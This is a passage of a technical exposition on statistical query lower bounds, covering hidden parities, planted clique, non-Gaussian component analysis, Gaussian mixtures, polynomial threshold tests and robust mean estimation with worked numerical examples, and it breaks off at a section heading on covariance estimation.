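The pairwise correlation of Dᵢ and Dⱼ is the absolute value of E_{D₀}[gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)]. When it is near zero, a query tuned to Dᵢ carries little information about Dⱼ. Feldman and colleagues define a problem's statistical dimension as the largest m for which it contains m alternatives whose correlations are at most γ between different alternatives and at most β between each alternative and itself. This extends the SQ dimension, which Blum and colleagues defined in 1994 for labelled data and which counts nearly uncorrelated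 labelling functions.

The theorem states that an SQ algorithm that detects the structure with tolerance τ, where τ² > γ, needs at least

m(τ² − γ)/(β − γ)

queries. The proof, adapted from one by Szörényi, is short:

1. Let the oracle answer every query with its exact average under D₀. The algorithm has to conclude that the data are pure noise.
2. If every one of these answers is also within τ of the true average under Dᵢ, the oracle could have given the same answers for Dᵢ, and the algorithm would have been wrong. So for each i, at least one query must have an average that shifts by more than τ under Dᵢ.
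3. Suppose one query h detects a set of a alternatives in this sense. Add up their gᵢ, with signs chosen to make all the shifts positive. The average of h times this sum is more than aτ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most the average square of the sum, which is no larger than aβ + a(a − 1)γ.
4. Hence a is at most (β − γ)/(τ² − γ). Dividing m by this number gives the bound.

Recovering the hidden structure is no easier. When each of the m alternatives has a different correct solution, what the algorithm outputs after seeing the null answers is right for only one of them, so its queries must rule out the other m − 1.

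Feldman and colleagues also prove the same query count for VSTAT(1/(3τ²)), which supports the usual translation of tolerance τ into about 1/τ² samples. *Agnostic Product Mixed State Tomography via Robust Statistics* (2025) translates τ more cautiously, into 1/τ samples, which is safe even for queries about very rare events.

### A hidden parity on 50 bits

The argument gives an exact calculation for a simple unlabelled problem. Each sample is a string of 50 bits. Under the null distribution, all 2^50 strings are equally likely. Each planted distribution has a hidden non-empty set S of positions and is uniform over the strings with an even number of ones in S. For example, if S = {3, 17, 40}, then either none or exactly two of bits 3, 17 and 40 are ones. Any single bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, unless it is the only bit in S.

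The function χ_S(x) is +1 if x has an even number of ones at the positions in S and −1 otherwise. The planted distribution gives strings with χ_S(x) = +1 twice their null probability and never produces the rest, so its g is χ_S. For two different sets S and T, the product χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is +1 on half of all strings and −1 on the other half, so the two alternatives have correlation zero. Each alternative has correlation 1 with itself. For example, with three bits, S = {2} and T = {2, 3}, the two functions agree on the four strings that end in 0 and disagree on the four that end in 1.

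When the hidden set is S, the average of a query h shifts by E[h(x)χ_S(x)], taken over uniform strings. Parseval's identity limits all these shifts at once:

Σ_S (E[h(x)χ_S(x)])² = E[h(x)²] ≤ 1.

With tolerance 0.001, a query detects S only if the squared shift exceeds one millionth, so each query detects at most a million sets. Excluding all 2^50 − 1 sets, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, therefore takes at least 1.1 × 10⁹ queries. For strings of d bits and tolerance τ, Feldman and colleagues show that at least τ²(2^d − 1) queries are needed. A randomised algorithm that is right two thirds of the time still needs at least a third as many.

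| Tolerance τ | Samples with this accuracy, about 1/τ² | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| 0.001 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 0.00001 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ |
| 0.00000003 | 10¹⁵ | 1 |

The last row is close to attainable. Hiding a parity on any set S shifts the expected value of the query (−1)^(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₄₉x₅₀) up or down by 2^(−25), so a single answer with error below half that shift reveals whether a parity is hidden. Estimating the expected value that accurately from data would take several times 10¹⁵ samples.

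The number of samples needed to identify S is far smaller. A wrong set passes the even-parity check on each sample with probability 1/2, so after 60 samples the expected number of wrong sets that pass every check is about 2^50/2^60, or roughly 1/1000. Sixty samples therefore almost always determine S. Gaussian elimination then finds it in a fraction of a second, so the problem is easy even though the SQ bound is correct.

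### The bound for planted clique

A single graph does not provide independent samples to average over, so Feldman and colleagues prove their bound for the bipartite version, in which each sample is an N-bit string that contains the planted 1s with probability K/N.

If two possible hidden sets share λ positions, their distributions have correlation (2^λ − 1)K²/N². Two random sets share K²/N positions on average, which is less than one when K is below √N. For N = 1,000,000 and K = 100, the average is 0.01, so about 99% of pairs share no positions and have correlation zero. But a few pairs share almost all their positions. At 99 shared positions the correlation exceeds 10²¹, so no useful γ can bound the correlation of every pair.

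Feldman and colleagues solve this problem by averaging the correlations. They take the largest M for which every group containing at least a 1/M share of the alternatives has average correlation at most γ̄. An SQ algorithm then needs at least M queries to VSTAT(1/(3γ̄)). Large overlaps barely raise the average because they are rare. In the example, each additional shared position roughly doubles the correlation but makes the overlap at least about a hundred times less common.

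The resulting theorem holds for every clique size K ≤ N^(1/2−δ), where δ is any positive constant. Any SQ algorithm that solves the problem with probability at least 2/3 needs N^Ω(log N) queries to VSTAT(N^(2−δ)/K²). For these K, the oracle's answers are at least as accurate as estimates from N^(1+δ) strings, while an N × N bipartite graph provides only N strings. The bound applies to both detection and recovery.

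Two SQ algorithms show that the theorem is nearly tight:

- The fast one asks how often each bit equals 1. The answer is 1/2 + K/(2N) for a hidden position and 1/2 for any other. It takes only N queries, but they require VSTAT(16N²/K²), or 1.6 billion strings' worth of accuracy in the example.
- The slow one asks, for every set of log₂ N positions, how often all of them equal 1. The answer is at least K/N if the whole set is hidden and only about half that if any position is not. VSTAT(25N/K), or 250,000 strings' worth of accuracy, is enough. But in the example there are more than 10¹⁰¹ sets to ask about.

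The slow algorithm also shows why the proof needs VSTAT. Its queries concern rare events, and answering them with STAT would require a tolerance of order K/N. The fast algorithm also works at that tolerance, so no super-polynomial lower bound against STAT can hold there.

The bound of N^Ω(log N) queries is quasi-polynomial, like the running time of the best known algorithm, although Reyzin calls it exponential. The bound is much larger if the hidden bits are only slightly more likely than the others to equal 1. With K = N^(1/3) and a probability of 1/2 + N^(−1/4), it is N^Ω(N^(1/3)) queries when the answers are about as accurate as estimates from order N^(3/2) strings.

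These statements describe growth with N and can be weak for a particular N. For N = 1,000,000, K = 100 and the accuracy that a million strings would give, the theorem's explicit constants give a lower bound of only about 3 × 10⁷ queries, which a computer could handle easily.

The theorem did rule out some approaches that had looked promising. One proposal was to find the clique by searching for a direction that maximizes the third or a higher moment of the data. Gradient ascent and random-walk versions of this search use only averages, so the bound applies to them.

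The theorem is proved only for the bipartite problem, which is at least as hard as the ordinary planted clique problem, so the lower bound need not carry over to the ordinary one. But all known algorithms for the ordinary problem adapt easily to the bipartite one, and Kunisky and Mao still cited the theorem in September 2026 among the main evidence for the planted clique conjecture.

### Reading an SQ bound

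An SQ lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, not even P ≠ NP, because it counts only queries. The algorithm may do unlimited computation between queries, and the query functions may be arbitrarily complicated. Each query takes at least one step, so a lower bound on queries is also a lower bound on the algorithm's running time. However, a problem that needs few queries can still require a long calculation afterwards.

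Under such a bound, an algorithm needs either many queries or at least one very accurate answer, so the bound does not by itself set a minimum number of samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues stress that their bounds limit running time, and that slow SQ algorithms with near-optimal sample complexity exist for every learning problem they consider. The parity problem also has such an algorithm, which queries χ_S for every set S. The average is 1 for the hidden set and 0 for all others, so a tolerance of 1/3 is enough to identify the hidden set. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 700 samples are enough to answer all 2^50 queries within that tolerance with 99% confidence.

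A more serious objection is that the oracle's errors are adversarial. In the proof, the oracle answers every query with the average under the null, which conceals the structure. Sampling errors are random and do not follow this pattern. An SQ bound for expectation maximisation therefore rules out any proof of success that relies only on each average being within the tolerance, but it does not strictly rule out the method working on real samples.

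Feldman and colleagues partly answer this objection with 1-STAT, an oracle that applies each yes-or-no query to one fresh sample and returns the true answer. An SQ algorithm can simulate 1-STAT by asking VSTAT for the probability of a "yes" and then tossing a coin with that bias. Simulating m answers takes m queries to VSTAT(m/δ²) and lowers the chance of success by at most δ. Any algorithm that takes one bit from each fresh sample therefore needs on the order of N²/K² samples to detect a planted bipartite clique, or about 10⁸ in the example. For such algorithms, the barrier remains even when the errors are random rather than adversarial. The result does not extend to algorithms that examine the same sample repeatedly.

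*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) observes that the model's predictions are often accurate in practice despite its worst-case errors. They can also be too pessimistic, as in the four-dimensional array problem that Maleki and colleagues describe. A better definition of dimension would not fix this, because *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) already defines dimensions that closely match the true query complexity from above and below. Where the prediction is still wrong, the cause is the restriction to averages.

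## Proving a lower bound by hiding one unusual direction in Gaussian noise

The SQ theorem requires a large collection of planted distributions that are almost uncorrelated with one another. For parities and cliques, the possible hidden sets give such a collection. For continuous data such as Gaussian mixtures, it was unclear how to construct one until 2017, when Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a general method. They start from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and alter it along a single hidden direction. Finding that direction is called non-Gaussian component analysis, a task that came from signal processing, where the aim was to find the interesting directions in data that otherwise look like noise.

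### The construction

1. Choose a distribution A on the real line whose first m moments equal those of the standard Gaussian N(0, 1). That is, the averages of x, x², …, x^m are the same under both.
2. Choose a unit vector v in d dimensions at random and keep it secret.
3. To draw a sample, draw z from the standard Gaussian N(0, I) in d dimensions and a number t from A. Then replace the part of z that lies along v with t: x = z − (v·z)v + tv.

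The resulting distribution, P_v, matches A along v and is standard Gaussian noise in all perpendicular directions. The null distribution is N(0, I).

A simple choice of A is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 0.1, centred at −0.949 and 0.949. Its mean is 0, its variance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and its third moment is 0 by symmetry. All three match N(0, 1), so m = 3. The fourth moment is 1.38, compared with 3 for N(0, 1). In d dimensions, P_v is then a pair of parallel pancakes, thin along v. Anyone who knew v could label 99.9% of the points correctly from the sign of v·x. The mean, the covariance matrix and all third moments are the same as for pure noise, so they give no information about v. The first moments that differ are the fourth-order ones, and their tensor has d⁴ entries.

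### Bounding the correlation of two directions

The pairwise correlation of P_u and P_v is, as before, the average of g_u(x)g_v(x) under the null. Since P_v differs from N(0, I) only along v, g_v depends only on v·x:

g_v(x) = A(v·x)/G(v·x) − 1,

where G is the density of N(0, 1).

The calculation uses Hermite polynomials, which play the role for Gaussian data that sines and cosines play for periodic signals. The first four are h₀ = 1, h₁ = x, h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2 and h₃ = (x³ − 3x)/√6. Under N(0, 1), the average of hᵢhⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. We write A/G as a sum of terms aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ is the average of hᵢ under A.

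- **Low orders vanish.** For i between 1 and m, hᵢ is a polynomial of degree at most m, so its average under A equals its average under N(0, 1), which is 0. Apart from a₀ = 1, only coefficients with i > m remain.
- **The rest add up to a distance.** The chi-squared distance of A from the Gaussian, χ²(A), is the average of (A/G − 1)² under N(0, 1). By the orthogonality of the hᵢ, it equals the sum of aᵢ² over i > m.
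- **Each order shrinks at its own rate.** Under the null, u·x and v·x are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ = u·v. The average of hᵢ(u·x)hⱼ(v·x) is ρⁱ if i = j and 0 otherwise. For i = j = 2, for instance, it is ½(1 + 2ρ² − 1) = ρ².

The pairwise correlation is therefore the sum of aᵢ²ρⁱ over i > m. Since |ρ| is at most 1, its absolute value is at most

|u·v|^(m+1) · χ²(A).

The powers of ρ have a geometric explanation. Projected onto u, the data from P_v follow a blurred copy of A, in which each value is ρ times a draw from A plus √(1 − ρ²) times a Gaussian. Blurring removes fine detail first, and if A matches the first m moments of N(0, 1), it differs from N(0, 1) only in fine detail. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the chi-squared distance of the blurred copy from N(0, 1) is at most ρ^(2(m+1)) times that of A. For ρ = 0.01 and m = 3 the factor is 10⁻¹⁶, so plotting the data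 along randomly chosen directions has almost no chance of revealing the hidden direction.

### From nearly orthogonal directions to a query bound

In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular. The overlap u·v of two independent random unit vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, and it exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/2). M vectors form about M²/2 pairs, so by a union bound there exist M unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are all at most t in absolute value, as long as M is below exp(dt²/4). For t = d^(c−1/2), with c a constant between 0 and 1/2, this limit on M is exp(d^(2c)/4), which is exponential in a power of d.

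These M distributions have correlations of at most γ = t^(m+1)·χ²(A) with each other and β = χ²(A) with themselves. The SQ theorem then applies directly. Once d exceeds a certain power of m, any SQ algorithm that learns P_v needs either 2^Ω(d^(c/2)) queries or at least one query with tolerance of order

d^(−(m+1)(1/4−c/2)) · √χ²(A).

Reaching that accuracy takes roughly d^((m+1)(1/2−c))/χ²(A) samples, and the exponent of d approaches (m+1)/2 as c approaches 0. The learning version also assumes that P_u and P_v are far apart in total variation when u and v are nearly perpendicular, so that no single answer is accurate for both.

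*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) points out that, if running time is ignored, the problem requires only on the order of d samples under mild conditions on A. A slow method can cover the sphere with a fine grid of 2^O(d) directions and compare the data along each one with A.

### The numbers for two pancakes in 10,000 dimensions

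For the two-pancake mixture with d = 10,000, typical overlaps are about 0.01 and χ²(A) is about 0.84. The correlation bound is therefore 0.01⁴ × 0.84, or a little under 10⁻⁸. When correlations are this small, a query needs a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴ to detect the hidden direction, which takes about 10⁸ samples. With unlimited computation, on the order of 10⁴ samples are enough.

A simple test based on the variance of a sample's squared length confirms the scale. This variance is 2d = 20,000 under the null and 19,998.4 under P_v, where the squared component along v varies less than it would for a Gaussian. The difference reaches one standard error at about 3 × 10⁸ samples.

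The estimate of 10⁸ ignores several things, two of which are harmless. The exact correlation at overlap 0.01 is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, roughly an eighth of the bound, and the SQ theorem requires τ² to exceed γ by a constant factor.

The number of directions matters more. Overlaps of 0.01 are typical, but exponentially many random directions cannot all have overlaps that small. Raising the limit to t = 0.1 allows about 7 × 10¹⁰ directions but makes γ about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The theorem then guarantees only that an algorithm needs about seven million queries or one query more accurate than 6,000 samples allow. Since 6,000 samples is below the statistical requirement, this form of the theorem proves no gap for m = 3 and d = 10,000.

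Averaging over directions gives a better bound for a single query. The average of (u·v)⁴ over random pairs of directions is 3/(d(d + 2)), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. For any fixed query with values between −1 and 1, the squared shift, averaged over all possible v, is at most this average times χ²(A). To detect a typical direction, a single query therefore needs the accuracy that about 4 × 10⁷ samples allow. If an algorithm makes many queries, one may happen to suit v, but the advantage from polynomially many queries grows more slowly than any power of d.

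For two pancakes, the gap is between about d and d² samples, and polynomial-time algorithms exist. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention a 2008 spectral algorithm by Brubaker and Vempala that learns such pairs. A super-polynomial gap requires the number of matched moments to grow with the size of the problem.

### Matching 2k − 1 moments with k components

Gaussian quadrature, a classical method of numerical integration, provides the points. It replaces the Gaussian average of a polynomial with a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at k points, and it is exact for degrees up to 2k − 1. The points are the roots of the k-th Hermite polynomial.

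To see why, we can divide a polynomial p of degree at most 2k − 1 by h_k, which gives p = q·h_k + r with q and r of degree below k. The Gaussian average of q·h_k is 0 because h_k is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. The polynomial h_k is also 0 at the chosen points, so p and r have the same Gaussian average and the same weighted sum over the points. Exactly one choice of the k weights makes the weighted sum equal the Gaussian average for every such r. Those weights are positive and sum to 1, so they define a probability distribution on the k points.

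| k | Points (weights) | Moments matched | First mismatch: points, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±1 (0.5 each) | 3 | fourth: 1, 3 |
| 3 | 0 (0.667), ±1.73 (0.167 each) | 5 | sixth: 9, 15 |
| 5 | 0 (0.533), ±1.36 (0.222 each), ±2.86 (0.011 each) | 9 | tenth: 825, 945 |

No distribution on k points can match all of the first 2k moments of a Gaussian, because the polynomial (x − x₁)²⋯(x − x_k)² has degree 2k and is 0 at every point, but its Gaussian average is positive.

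Multiplying the points by √(1 − δ) and adding independent Gaussian noise of variance δ turns them into Gaussians of variance δ. The rescaled points match the first 2k − 1 moments of N(0, 1 − δ), so with the noise added they match the same moments of N(0, 1). For k = 2 and δ = 0.1, this gives the mixture used above. Hiding A along v produces k parallel pancakes with centres √(1 − δ)xᵢv. They share a covariance matrix, with variance δ along v and 1 in every direction orthogonal to v.

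The pancakes must be thin enough to barely overlap, given that neighbouring points are at least about 1/√k apart. But making them too thin can weaken the bound, because the bound gets weaker as χ²(A) grows, and χ²(A) can be as large as exp(O(k))/√δ. Diakonikolas and colleagues take δ of order 1/(k² log²(k + 1/ε)), which puts every two components at total variation distance at least 1 − ε and keeps χ²(A) below exp(O(k))·log(1/ε).

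Their figure of about k log d samples for learning this family is too low if v can point in any direction. Describing v even roughly takes a number of bits proportional to d, and each sample in the two-pancake example provides less than one bit. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the sample complexity of learning k Gaussians as kd, up to logarithmic factors. With this corrected figure, the gap is still super-polynomial when k grows.

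### The theorem for Gaussian mixtures

The theorem covers mixtures of k Gaussians in d dimensions, where d is at least a constant times k⁸ log³(1/ε). It allows the algorithm two favourable assumptions. Every two components are at total variation distance at least 1 − ε, and neither the distances between centres nor the largest width exceeds the smallest width by more than a factor polynomial in k and log(1/ε). Even so, any SQ algorithm that outputs a distribution within total variation distance 1/2 of the mixture needs at least

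2^Ω(d^(1/8)) ≥ d^(2k)

queries to STAT(O(d)^(−k/6)) or to VSTAT(O(d)^(k/3)).

The algorithm must either make more than d^(2k) queries or get an answer as accurate as about d^(k/3) samples allow. The method can give a larger exponent than k/3. The proof sets c = 1/4, which gives k/2, and then lowers the exponent to k/3 to absorb the factor exp(O(k)) in χ²(A). Choosing c close to 0 brings the exponent close to k for large d.

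The condition on d is demanding. For k = 5, k⁸ is 390,625, so even if the constant is 1, the theorem as stated does not cover five components in 100 dimensions.

The bound matches the d^O(k) time of the best known algorithms up to the constant in the exponent. For example, estimating all moments up to order 2k distinguishes the pancakes from noise with about d^(2k) queries. Because the components barely overlap, the theorem also shows that good separation alone does not make general mixtures easy.

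The outermost quadrature points have exponentially small weights, so the theorem is consistent with algorithms that run faster when no weight is tiny. For equal weights, Diakonikolas and colleagues, in their work on parallel pancakes, instead use a design, which is a set of k points whose unweighted averages match t Gaussian moments. The construction first replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that has the same t moments but is supported on an interval of length O(√t). A 2015 theorem of Kane then produces a design on this interval. The design's size depends on the largest possible ratio between how far a degree-t polynomial with average 0 rises above zero and how far it dips below. On this interval the ratio is at most 2^O(t), so k points can match on the order of log k moments. This gives the d^Ω(log k) bound for equal weights, which holds even for just detecting the mixture.

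### When the bound weakens or fails

Suppose the two pancakes are centred at ±1 instead of ±0.949, so that the variance along v is 1.1 and no longer matches the Gaussian's variance of 1. The expansion then gains a term a₂²ρ², which is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at overlap 0.01, much larger than the fourth-order term. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix points towards v once n exceeds roughly d/0.1², or a million samples, instead of the 10⁸ estimated before. In general, if the moments of order j don't match, an algorithm can detect the structure by estimating the d^j entries of the order-j moment tensor.

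**A is too close to Gaussian.** A small χ²(A) raises both the number of samples in the SQ bound and the statistical requirement. If the pancakes are thickened until their variance along v is 0.9, with centres at ±0.316, the first three moments still match, but χ²(A) falls to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The SQ estimate d²/χ²(A) rises to 6 × 10¹² for d = 10⁴. The statistical requirement is now of order d/χ²(A), or about 6 × 10⁸, so comparing the SQ estimate with d would greatly overstate the gap.

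The same correlations yield this statistical limit. For n samples, the chi-squared distance between the planted data, averaged over v, and the null data is

E[(1 + correlation of P_u and P_v)ⁿ] − 1,

where u and v are independent random directions. While this is close to 0, no method of any kind can detect the structure reliably, and for m ≥ 2 it stays close to 0 until n is of order d/χ²(A). The factor χ²(A) cancels from the ratio of the two requirements, which leaves d^((m−1)/2). A distribution that matches only the mean produces no gap by this argument, however subtle its shape.

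The chi-squared distance χ²(A) is infinite whenever A puts positive probability on a single point. For the two pancakes, it is 0.84 at δ = 0.1, 4.8 at δ = 0.01 and 57 at δ = 0.0001, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 0. Each alternative's correlation with itself, β, then also grows without bound, and the number of queries that the SQ theorem guarantees drops to zero. But the correlation between different directions at overlap 0.01 rises only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, because all the growth in χ²(A) is in high-order coefficients, which the powers of ρ suppress. This suggests that the weakness is in the proof method, at least for SQ algorithms.

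### Removing the chi-squared condition

*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2023) confirmed this. Its lower bound requires only that A match an even number m of moments. Any SQ algorithm then needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or a query with tolerance of roughly d^(−m/4), which corresponds to d^(m/2) samples.

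The proof fixes one query f and measures how much its average changes when v is random, rather than counting correlated alternatives. Expanding f in d-dimensional Hermite polynomials splits this change into one term per order. Moment matching removes the terms up to order m. Each higher term measures how well a fixed tensor lines up with v, and a random v almost never lines up well. The chance that the average changes noticeably is therefore exponentially small, so even a long list of queries probably contains no useful one. Because the high-order coefficients of A may be infinite, the proof first cuts off the rare large values of A.

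The moments of A need to match those of the Gaussian only approximately. If the averages under A and the Gaussian differ by at most ν for every polynomial of degree at most m with mean square 1 under the Gaussian, the tolerance in the bound rises by about ν. The theorem also covers hidden subspaces of more than one dimension.

The newer theorem is more general, but its bound is weaker when χ²(A) is moderate. The older theorem gives a lower bound of up to d^((m+1)/2) samples, while the newer one gives d^(m/2) and requires m to be even. Two pancakes match three moments, but the newer theorem can use only two of them, so its bound is about d samples, no more than the problem needs statistically. Still, the exponent is nearly the best possible under the newer theorem's weak assumptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct an A with tiny spikes at ±√d that a single query of tolerance about d^(−(m+2)/4)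 detects. The query is a polynomial in the squared length of the sample.

In the hidden-hyperplane problem, either the data are standard Gaussian or at least a fraction α of them lie exactly in an unknown (d − 1)-dimensional subspace. On the order of d/α samples are enough to distinguish the two cases, because any d points in the subspace are linearly dependent, while d Gaussian points are almost surely independent. The old theorem does not cover this problem because A, the distribution along the hidden direction, has a spike of weight α at 0, which makes its chi-squared distance infinite. If α is small enough, A can still match any given number of moments of the standard Gaussian, with a small polynomial correction between −1 and 1 compensating for the spike. The required SQ accuracy is therefore d^(−f(α)), where f(α) grows without limit as α shrinks.

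The bound applies only to SQ algorithms. Lattice methods are outside this class and can find v from about d samples when A is supported on a few exact points.

### Polynomial threshold tests

In November 2025, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the evidence to another class of algorithms, polynomial threshold tests. Such a test computes a polynomial of degree r in all nd numbers of the data set and reports a hidden structure if the result is above a threshold. The polynomial has up to about (nd)^r coefficients, so r is a rough measure of running time.

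Earlier bounds for polynomials covered only those whose averages under the two hypotheses are far apart compared with their standard deviations. This separation is sufficient for a test to work but not necessary. Suppose a single sample equals 0 with probability 0.99 under the null and 0.000001 with probability 0.99 under the alternative, and is otherwise drawn from a standard Gaussian under both. Checking whether the sample exceeds 0.0000005 gives the right answer about 99% of the time. But no polynomial of degree up to 10 separates the averages by even a thousandth of a standard deviation, because the occasional Gaussian draws dominate the polynomial's variance.

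The new theorem covers every low-degree threshold test. Let A match an even number m of moments, and let r and m be smaller than a certain small power of d. If n is below d^((1/4−c)m), where the constant c can be arbitrarily small, then the test's probability of reporting a structure differs by at most 0.11 between the two hypotheses. The theorem needs no condition on χ²(A). Since about d samples suffice statistically, it establishes a gap only when m is greater than 4.

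The proof replaces Gaussian samples with planted ones, one at a time, and bounds the effect of each replacement. A threshold is an abrupt jump, so the proof first substitutes a smooth function that almost always agrees with it. Replacing one sample changes the data only along v. In a Taylor expansion of the smooth function along v, the terms up to order m have the same average before and after the replacement. The remaining terms are small because, for a random v, the smooth function changes slowly in that direction. Much of this argument comes from work on pseudorandom generators, whose outputs must pass the same kind of polynomial test.

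For mixtures of k Gaussians, they find that about d^(k/2) samples are required, an exponent about half that given by the SQ argument. Part of the difference is real, because threshold tests can beat the other bounds on some distributions. In one example, A takes a value R somewhat larger than d^(1/4) with probability about R^(−m), up to a factor polynomial in m, and the rest of A is adjusted to match m moments. A sample in which A equals R is unusually long. With d = 10,000, m = 4 and R = 30, this value adds 900 to a squared length whose standard deviation is 141. About 30⁴ = 810,000 samples, up to that factor, should include such an outlier, whereas the SQ bound suggests that d² = 10⁸ are needed. A polynomial of degree about 4 log n can detect the outlier by raising each sample's excess squared length to a high even power and adding up the results, so that the largest excess dominates the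 sum.

The SQ theorem is still correct here. The outlier is a rare event, and for such events the usual conversion of tolerance τ into 1/τ² samples overestimates the number of samples needed. For this A, the overestimate accounts for the whole discrepancy.

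## Gaps caused by corrupted data and by sparsity

Hiding one altered direction in Gaussian noise also produces gaps for a single Gaussian if an adversary has corrupted part of the data. Theorists use three models of this adversary, who controls a fraction η of the data. In Huber's model, the oldest, the adversary can only add points, so the data come from (1 − η)P + ηQ, where P is the distribution of interest and Q is arbitrary. In the total variation model, the adversary can also remove points, so the data may come from any distribution within total variation distance η of P. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects all n sampled points and replaces up to ηn of them.

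### The mean of a corrupted Gaussian

Suppose the clean points come from N(μ, I) and we want to estimate μ. An error of order η is unavoidable even with unlimited data, because the adversary can turn two Gaussians whose means are about η apart into the same distribution. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a slow method that achieves this error with about d/η² samples. It takes the median of the data along each of 2^O(d) directions and combines the medians with a large linear program. Clean data would require just as many samples for the same accuracy, so the corruption does not raise the sample complexity.

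Simple fast methods do much worse. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.01, a typical clean point is at distance √d = 100 from μ. An adversary who puts 1% of the points at distance 100, all in the same direction, shifts the average by 1, a hundred times η. Discarding distant points does not help, because none of these points is unusually far from the centre. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can also give an error of order η√d, which is about 1.

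Filtering, which *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced, relies on the variance. If a fraction η of the points shifts the average by r in some direction, those points lie r/η out in that direction on average. They therefore add about η(r/η)² = r²/η to the variance. In the example, the variance along the outliers' direction rises from 1 to about 100. The algorithm has four steps:

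1. Discard points that are much further than √d from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the remaining points and its largest eigenvalue.
3. If the eigenvalue is close to 1, output the average of the points.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto the corresponding eigenvector, remove or down-weight those with extreme projections, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 may discard some clean points, but it discards more outliers, so the data become cleaner in each round. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the largest eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, the average is within O(r₀ + √(ηλ)) of μ, so stopping at step 3 is safe. Here r₀ reflects how much deleting a fraction η of the clean points can change their average and variance. For about d/η² Gaussian samples, r₀ is of order η√log(1/η), and filtering achieves error of this order in polynomial time.

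*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a direct implementation of the method often removed no outliers because its steps were too conservative. A tuned version worked in hundreds of dimensions and recovered a map of Europe from corrupted genetic data.

### How the adversary hides a shift

The extra factor √log(1/η) comes from an adversary who removes points as well as adding them. Suppose η = 0.01 and the clean points follow N(0, 1) along a single direction. The adversary removes the top 1% of the points, all above 2.33, and puts the same number at −2.74. This moves the average to −0.054, more than five times η from its true value. But the variance is still 1, because the loss of the upper tail offsets what the new points add, so the covariance matrix doesn't reveal the corruption.

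The third moment does reveal the corruption, since around the new average it is about −0.24, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. But a more careful adversary can match higher moments too. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) construct a distribution A that agrees with N(0, 1) in its first m moments, with m of order log^(1/4)(1/η), and is within total variation distance η of N(100η, 1). They start from the density of N(100η, 1) and add a small polynomial on the central part of the line to correct the moments. Hiding A along a random direction v gives a corrupted version of a Gaussian with mean 100ηv, and the low-order moments of the corrupted distribution match those of pure noise. The correlation bound for hidden directions applies to these data.

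The resulting theorem gives the exponents. For any constant c with 0 < c ≤ 1/2 and large enough d, an SQ algorithm with error O(η log(1/η)^(1/2−c)) needs either

d^Ω(log(1/η)^(c/2))

queries or at least one answer with tolerance d^(−Ω(log(1/η)^(c/2))). An error of O(η) corresponds to c = 1/2, so the exponent of d is then at least of order log^(1/4)(1/η).

The same paper gives an algorithm that, for fixed η, reaches error O(η) with time and samples of order d^O(√log(1/η)). The algorithm extends filtering to higher moments: whenever a moment tensor of order up to about √log(1/η) differs noticeably from the Gaussian tensor, it uses the difference to find and remove outliers. Once the moments match in nearly all directions, the estimate must be accurate in those directions, and the algorithm searches the few remaining directions exhaustively.

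These exponents grow very slowly. At η = 0.01, log(1/η) is 4.6, its fourth root is 1.5 and its square root is 2.1. The possible gain is also modest, since √log(1/η) is still less than 4 at η = 0.000001. The gap is super-polynomial only in the limit of very small η.

The gap also depends on the exact assumptions. In Huber's model, the adversary cannot remove a tail to offset the variance of the points it adds, and Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm with error O(η). The gap also disappears if the clean distribution is known only to have identity covariance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, because then no method, efficient or not, can guarantee an error below order η√log(1/η). According to *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match the best possible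 error for Gaussians when nearly half the data are corrupt.

Corruption raises the statistical requirement for detection, an increase easily mistaken for a computational gap. Deciding whether μ is 0 or has length at least ε takes on the order of √d/ε² clean samples. If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε/100 of the data, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least order d samples, however long it runs. For d = 10,000 and a fixed ε, the requirement grows by a factor of about a hundred.

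Two papers from March 2026 find much larger gaps when the adversary can only remove data. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) studies the case where whether a value is missing may depend on the value itself. The error can be made arbitrarily small with enough data. With unlimited computation, estimating the mean within a fixed error ρ takes a number of samples proportional to d. SQ algorithms need roughly d^(1/ρ²) samples, and a polynomial-time algorithm nearly achieves this. For covariance estimation, SQ algorithms need about d^(1/ρ) samples, while linear regression has no large gap. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) also proves an SQ bound in which the exponent of d grows as the inverse square of the error.

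### The covariance of a corrupted Gaussian

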